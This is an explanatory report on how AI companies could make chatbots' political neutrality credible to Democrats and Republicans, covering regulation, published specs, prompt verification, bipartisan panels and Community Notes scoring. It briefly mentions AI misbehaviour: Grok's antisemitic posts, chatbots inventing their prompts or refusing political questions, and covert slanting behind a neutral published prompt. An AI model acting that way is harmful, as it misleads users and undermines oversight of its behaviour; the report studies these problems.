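The European Union's Digital Services Act regulates feeds but doesn't define political balance. Platforms must explain in plain language the main factors that determine what they recommend. The largest platforms must also offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user and assess the risks their systems pose to elections and public debate. They must pay for yearly independent audits and give approved researchers access to data.

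The alternative feed gives users a choice, but the 2023 experiment on X suggests that switching the algorithm off may not undo its effects. Giving researchers access seems to help credibility more, since it lets people outside both the company and the government check for political bias.

Even these rules have become a partisan issue in the United States. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Senior members of the Trump administration condemned the fine as an attack on American companies and free speech.

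## Ways to make political tuning credible to opposing parties

A company that wants both Democrats and Republicans to trust its chatbot could promise to make it neutral. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no company could fully keep that promise. (Jillian Fisher also led the experiment with covertly liberal and conservative chatbots.)

Their argument is partly philosophical and partly technical. The idea of neutrality already rests on values such as tolerance and civility. Moderate politics, the midpoint between left and right, is itself a position, and staying silent tends to help whichever side is stronger. On the technical side, training data and human feedback carry people's opinions into a model. Because a model's answers vary at random, even one that was balanced on average would sometimes give a slanted answer.

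Fisher and colleagues conclude that developers should settle for approximate neutrality, since neutrality can be a matter of degree. A chatbot can refuse a political question, sidestep it, set out every reasonable view, or give a slanted answer and label it as slanted. Each option has drawbacks. If someone asks how much of the budget should go to schools and the chatbot gives only the current share, some readers will take that as an endorsement. When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet about universal human rights, it presented several viewpoints 69% of the time, though they thought a direct answer was appropriate.

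How widely the argument applies depends on what neutrality means. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect. Rawls thought nobody could achieve all three together, and singled out neutrality of effect as impossible. A widely used chatbot will surely affect politics somehow, but its developer can still try not to favour either party and can apply the same procedure to both.

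The best reply is probably Stray's argument in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) that neutrality of effect would be a bad goal even if it were possible. A company could train a chatbot to leave people's voting intentions unchanged, but the chatbot would then have to hide good arguments, or even lie, whenever the truth might change someone's mind. Stray prefers a test adapted from Wikipedia's neutrality policy, under which a text is neutral if people on each side of a dispute agree that it presents their view fairly. Researchers can measure this with a survey. In the later experiment on balanced approval, Stray and colleagues found at least one answer for each of their 20 issues that scored above 0.60 with both sides.

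This doesn't refute Fisher and colleagues, because someone still has to decide which sides count. Stray concedes that this decision may be the hardest part. A survey can probably handle only three to five groups, and someone could try to make a fringe position look more popular than it is. The method can still support a more modest claim, that people on particular sides of a particular issue considered an answer fair. Outsiders can test that claim, unlike a claim to have removed all politics from a chatbot.

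### What credibility needs

A company's word isn't enough even for the modest claim, because a company with a slanted chatbot would say the same thing. The claim becomes credible to both parties if outsiders can check it, if the company has something to lose should it prove false, and if Democrats and Republicans both accept whoever does the checking.

A proposal can meet one of these conditions and fail another. Anyone can read a published prompt, but the company can change it without penalty. A government certificate might carry a heavy penalty for cheating but reassure mainly the president's supporters.

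### Published rules and prompts

Behaviour specifications, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, make political tuning more credible mainly by setting a standard in advance. If a specification says that the chatbot won't volunteer opinions on abortion, anyone can ask the chatbot about abortion a few hundred times and count the violations, which is much harder to do with a promise to be "balanced".

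A company that breaks its own specification mostly risks embarrassment, though the FTC's proposed deception policy could add a legal penalty. The company can also rewrite the document when it becomes inconvenient, but dated copies of every version would at least make the changes visible.

System prompts are more specific, and publishing them lets people look for political instructions directly. The Future of Life Institute found in November 2025 that xAI's public collection included even the text the company inserts into API requests. But Willison noticed that the collection had left out the sentence xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts. Readers therefore need a way to check whether a published prompt is the one in use.

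| Method | What it could show | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the chatbot to repeat its prompt | A possible wording | The chatbot may refuse or make something up |
| Compare its answers over time | That something has changed | It doesn't show what changed |
| Fingerprint the model's internal calculations | A changed model or prompt | The company has to cooperate |
| Prove the calculation mathematically | That a particular model produced the answer | Proofs can be slow, and the company has to cooperate |
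| Have secure hardware record what it loaded | Which software and model files a server started with | Users have to trust the hardware and whoever inspected the software |

Outsiders can do only the first two without the company's help. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes a statistical test that compares answers from a company's service with answers from a trusted copy of the model. With about ten answers per question, its median success rate at detecting various alterations was 77.4%. Nobody outside the company has a trusted copy of a closed model such as GPT-6.2 Astra, so outside testers can only compare its current answers with its earlier ones. This comparison might detect an unannounced edit, but it can't show that the original prompt matched the published version. It would also miss an instruction about immigration if none of the questions concerned immigration.

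Much stronger checks are possible if the company cooperates. In one method, TOPLOC, the company commits to short fingerprints of the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. Changing the prompt changes those numbers, so a verifier can detect the substitution. Another method, zkLLM, produces a mathematical proof that the model ran correctly, without revealing the model. It works for models with up to 13 billion parameters, but each proof takes up to 15 minutes, far too slow for a conversation.

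*FlashProve-Next* (2026) sets a more ambitious goal, a proof for commercial models that anyone could check on an ordinary computer. Its design keeps the system prompt secret, which suits a business protecting its product. Voters worried about slant would need the company to publish the prompt and tie the proof to that text.

Secure hardware may be more practical. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a server that produces evidence of the software it started with. That software contains fingerprints of the approved model files and will not load any others. A company could presumably do the same with its system prompt by publishing the text, including its fingerprint in the approved software, and letting a user's device check that the two match. Text that differs for each user, such as a summary of earlier conversations, would need separate treatment.

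Even perfect verification of a system prompt would not show how the model was trained. A company could run the neutral prompt it published on a model it had trained to favour one party. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "Political Nutrition Label" to fill part of this gap. It would report a model's leanings on several dimensions, such as economic and social issues, and describe its training data and the people who rated its answers. They leave open who should decide what goes on the label. If the company fills it in, the objection to companies grading themselves also applies.

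### Panels drawn from both parties

A panel of readers can judge a chatbot without knowing anything about its training. Surveys by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, and by Stray and colleagues, have shown that asking people on both sides to rate anonymous answers works as a research method.

A panel with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans could still have far more supporters than opponents of the death penalty. Stray and colleagues found that their participants' views on the death penalty and labour unions had little to do with the general divide between liberals and conservatives. Asking people for their position on each issue, as they did, avoids the problem.

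The panel also has to be fairly large. Suppose individual approval scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale. With 200 people on each side, the approval gap between them would have a margin of error of about 0.06. A panel of that size could detect the 0.12 gap for GPT-5.4's default answers, but it would be too small to be confident about Claude's gap of 0.06. With 1,000 people on each side, the margin falls to about 0.03.

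Panels should be acceptable to both parties, at least in principle, because people from both do the judging. But a company loses little from a bad result unless customers notice or a contract depends on it. It could also prepare for the test if it knew the questions, so the organisers should keep some of them secret and collect the answers through ordinary user accounts.

The existing studies don't show whether people would trust the verdict of a panel they weren't on. Participants gave their views on answers they had read themselves. None of the studies tested whether other Republicans would trust Claude more if they were told that a Republican panel had approved of it.

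### Independent testing bodies

Someone has to run the panel. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall suggests that outside organisations could help set common tests, certify evaluation methods and check what companies report about their models. Hall would have them verify that a company is clear about its approach to contested questions but let the company choose that approach, so that a small group of experts doesn't decide what counts as truth for every chatbot.

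This limit would make a testing body easier for both parties to accept, but less useful to someone who wants to know whether a chatbot is fair. A chatbot with a strong political lean could pass if the company documented the lean clearly. The body could avoid this problem by publishing the panel's ratings alongside its certificate, without setting a pass mark for them.

Independence alone won't win over both parties. Professional fact-checkers are independent of the politicians they check, yet *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* (Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs, 2024) cites a 2019 survey in which 70% of Republicans and half of all American adults considered fact-checkers biased. A testing body for chatbots could easily get the same reputation, especially if it kept reaching the same conclusion about whether the leading models lean left.

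The body would probably be more credible if it had people from both parties choose the questions together before anyone saw the answers, and if it released every question and answer after each round. A suspicious group could then have its own panel rate the answers. Neither measure would force a company to take part, or to stay. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would drop the outside fact-checkers it had used in the United States for years. A certificate that large customers required would be harder to give up.

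### Scoring that rewards agreement across groups

Community Notes lets users of X add context to misleading posts, without using experts or party quotas. Contributors write notes and rate one another's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if contributors who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful, an approach researchers call bridging.

Twitter began testing the system in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. At first it showed a note if at least 84% of raters found it helpful, which meant that a large enough group from one side could push a note through. At the end of February 2022 it switched to the method that Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe. It predicts each rating with the equation

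predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is how favourably people rate notes in general, iᵤ is how lenient the rater is, fᵤ is the rater's viewpoint, and fₙ is the note's viewpoint. If fᵤ and fₙ have the same sign, their product is positive and the model predicts a better rating. The last term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness after accounting for everyone's viewpoint, and it must be at least 0.40 for the note to appear.

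Nobody tells the software who is a Democrat or a Republican. It starts with only the ratings and looks for the values that predict them best:

minimise the sum of (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (iᵤ² + iₙ² + μ²) + 0.03 × (fᵤ² + fₙ²)

The last two terms penalise large values. The penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoint, so the software attributes ratings to shared politics where it can and only the remainder to the note itself.

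The table shows what this does when μ is 0.3, all raters are equally lenient, and viewpoints are −1 for the left and +1 for the right. It leaves out the penalties.

| Illustrative note | Left raters who find it helpful | Right raters who find it helpful | All raters | iₙ | fₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 90% | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| B | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 80% | 0.5 | 0 |

For note A, the equation has to give 1 for the right (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5) and 0 for the left (0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5). For note B, it has to give 0.8 for both sides, so the viewpoint term is zero and iₙ is 0.5. The old rule would have shown note A and rejected note B. The new rule does the opposite, and recruiting another 900 right-wing raters wouldn't get note A shown.

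*Needs More Ratings* (2026) reports that X now recalculates the scores every hour for about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters, and also requires fₙ to be between −0.5 and 0.5. The penalty on helpfulness currently works as if every note started with about nine extra ratings of zero. A note like B would therefore need roughly 36 ratings before its score passed 0.40.

#### Evidence on trust by party

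Wojcik and colleagues, who all worked at Twitter, tested the method on random samples of its users. People rated notes chosen by the bridging method as more helpful than notes chosen by simpler rules, by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans. In a later survey of 15,935 people, nearly 80% of Democrats and almost half of Republicans found the bridging method's notes helpful. Bridging therefore seems to have narrowed the partisan gap but not closed it.

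Drolsbach and colleagues measured trust more directly by showing 1,810 Americans 36 posts, half of them misleading. Depending on the group, the misleading posts carried a short warning from experts, a short warning from the community, a full community note, or nothing. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.59 for the expert warning, 0.57 for the community warning and 0.63 for the note. The table shows how much higher trust was for the note than for the expert warning, in percentage points.

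| Misleading post | Biden supporters | Trump supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Politically neutral | +7.4 | +4.2 |
| Suited the other side | +4.5 | +4.0 |
| Suited the reader's own side | +6.4 | +2.3 |

Both groups trusted notes more in every case, although Trump supporters' trust rose least when the note contradicted something that suited them. The explanation seems to account for the increase, since people trusted a bare community warning slightly less than an expert one. The experiment included no expert explanations, so it can't show whether people would have trusted the same text less if experts had written it. For a chatbot company, the result suggests that explaining an answer may matter more than having a crowd back it.

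Bridging may also change how the raters behave. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared 8,805 notes from before and after the switch. Contributors disagreed more often afterwards (the share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%), but less along party lines (a score for how neatly they split into two opposing camps fell from 0.74 to 0.65). X was changing in other ways at the same time, so the new rule may not be the only cause. Independent readers rated the later notes higher, but with only 160 notes the difference could be chance.

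Because notes require agreement, most never appear. Bertani and colleagues cite research showing that only about 13% of posts with at least one proposed note ever display one, on average 26 hours after the post. Half of a post's reposts on X happen within about six hours. The most divisive posts also seem the least likely to get a note that both sides accept, although readers may need one most on these posts.

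Community Notes is much easier for outsiders to check than the other proposals. X publishes the scoring code and the ratings, so anyone can recalculate the results and see whether the company has favoured a note. But X owns the system and can change the rules, so if it cheated, it would still mainly risk its reputation. The design has spread to Meta, whose *Community Notes* also requires agreement among contributors who normally disagree.

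#### Using the method for chatbots

A company could have people rate a chatbot's answers, calculate iₙ for each answer and train the model to give answers that score highly. Usually only one person reads each answer, so the company would need a panel to rate a sample and a second model to predict how people with different viewpoints would rate the rest.

Using a single number for each rater's viewpoint could also cause trouble. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X uses one dimension to avoid fitting noise, and expects to add more as its data grow. On an issue like the death penalty, where opinions don't follow the usual political divide, raters with different general politics might agree with one another and outvote everyone on the other side of that issue. The answer would then appear to have support from both sides of the issue when it had support from only one. The approval method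 of Stray and colleagues handles this better because it asks people where they stand on the issue itself.

### Public input into a model's principles

The methods so far are used to evaluate a model's answers after it produces them. A company can instead ask the public what principles the model should follow. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The organizers used Polis, an online tool that sorts participants into opinion groups by how they vote, and favored proposals with support across the groups.

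The resulting constitution shared roughly half its ideas with the one Anthropic's staff had written. Anthropic then trained one small model on each. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on a standard test and did about as well on language and mathematics. But the two models reflected similar political views, so the public's rules seem to have done little to change the model's political slant.

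Selecting principles by cross-group support can give quite different results from a simple vote. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), on a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, describes a rule that ranks each statement by its support in the group that likes it least. Suppose 90% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support one principle, while 62% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans support another. With equal numbers from each party, the first wins a simple vote, with 65% support overall to the second's 61%. The second wins under the peacebuilders' rule because its lowest support in either party is 60%, compared with 40% for the first.

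The principles that pass such a rule tend to be general. Nearly everyone can support "present balanced information" but still disagree about whether an answer on gun control is balanced. The company still has to turn the principle into training, which outsiders can't see. It can also ignore the public's advice without serious consequences.

In 2025, OpenAI had about 1,000 people from various countries judge possible answers to contested questions, compared their judgements with its Model Spec, and changed some passages of the Spec where the two differed. Judging specific answers leaves less room for interpretation than voting on principles, but OpenAI still decided which changes to accept.

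Public input may do the most to increase acceptance, since people might more readily trust rules that voters like them helped write. This is only a plausible guess, because neither project tested whether hearing about the process increased Democrats' or Republicans' trust in the chatbot. The opinion groups in Anthropic's experiment were also based on how people voted on the proposals, so they may not have matched the parties.

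### One neutral default or a choice of leanings

Companies could also let users choose a conservative, liberal or neutral assistant instead of offering everyone the same one. Fisher and colleagues compare this with the press, where newspapers have a slant but readers can choose among them. This approach works only if the products differ and people know which way each one leans. When Fisher and colleagues wrote in 2025, most models leaned the same way.

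An openly conservative assistant is easier to make credible in one respect, because it doesn't claim to be neutral and its users can judge whether it is as conservative as advertised. But this openness gives a Democrat no more reason to trust it, so offering assistants with different leanings may give each party one it trusts but none that both trust. Hall notes that social media has already begun to split this way, with Bluesky attracting progressives, X leaning right and Truth Social catering to Trump's supporters.

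However, people who can adjust their news feeds don't always choose to see more of their own side. *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (Liu, Shivaram and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a news recommender in the autumn of 2021. The participants were 102 American voters recruited online, who each voted 30 articles up or down. Half could also see what the system had inferred about their politics and use sliders to change the political leaning and amount of news on each of 11 topics.

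Liu and colleagues scored each article's outlet from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative) and measured how extreme a feed was by its average distance from zero. They divided participants by how extreme their feeds were at the start.

| Starting feed | Change in extremeness, with sliders | Change in extremeness, votes only |
|---|---|---|
| Least extreme third | +0.15 | −0.12 |
| Middle third | −0.43 | about −0.12 |
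| Most extreme third | −0.40 | about −0.01 |

People with partisan feeds used the sliders to make them more moderate, while people with moderate feeds made theirs slightly less so. The sliders didn't make the feeds more diverse. On a scale from 0 to 1, the political diversity of the recommended articles fell by 0.17 with the sliders and 0.16 without them. A feed can become both less extreme and less diverse if centrist articles replace a mixture of liberal and conservative ones.

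These results are fragile because each cell in the table represents only about 17 people, and none of the differences between the two groups would remain significant after the researchers' own correction for multiple tests. The session lasted about an hour, and people who know that researchers are watching may choose more balanced news than they would at home. A finding more relevant to trust is that people without the sliders first said their articles had been politically diverse, but many changed their minds when they saw a chart of what they had read. Users apparently can't judge a feed's balance well just by reading it, so anyone offering a choice of leanings should also show users the political mix they are getting.

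Other evidence suggests that people favour their own side when the choice is explicit. In the headline experiment by He and colleagues, most people who could choose a fact-checking chatbot picked the one from their side. The results may differ because a slider lets people move a little towards the centre, whereas people choosing between two partisan chatbots have to pick a side.

A recommender could instead be built to counter sorting. *Constructing Political Coordinates* (Earl, Ding and colleagues, 2025) proposes one that finds users whose views on a topic oppose the reader's and recommends what those users read. The paper tests it only on simulated users, so it doesn't show whether real users would get annoyed and leave.

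For a general-purpose chatbot, a neutral default with optional leanings seems better than making everyone choose a leaning. The approval ratings suggest most people give up little with a balanced answer, and someone who wants the conservative case on taxes can ask for it. Stray also points out that a popular chatbot has to answer questions about thousands of disputes nobody planned for. When people ask language models which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to, the answer depends on whether they ask in Armenian or Azerbaijani. An American who has chosen a liberal or conservative assistant hasn't expressed a view on Nagorno-Karabakh, so the company still needs a default answer it can defend to both sides.
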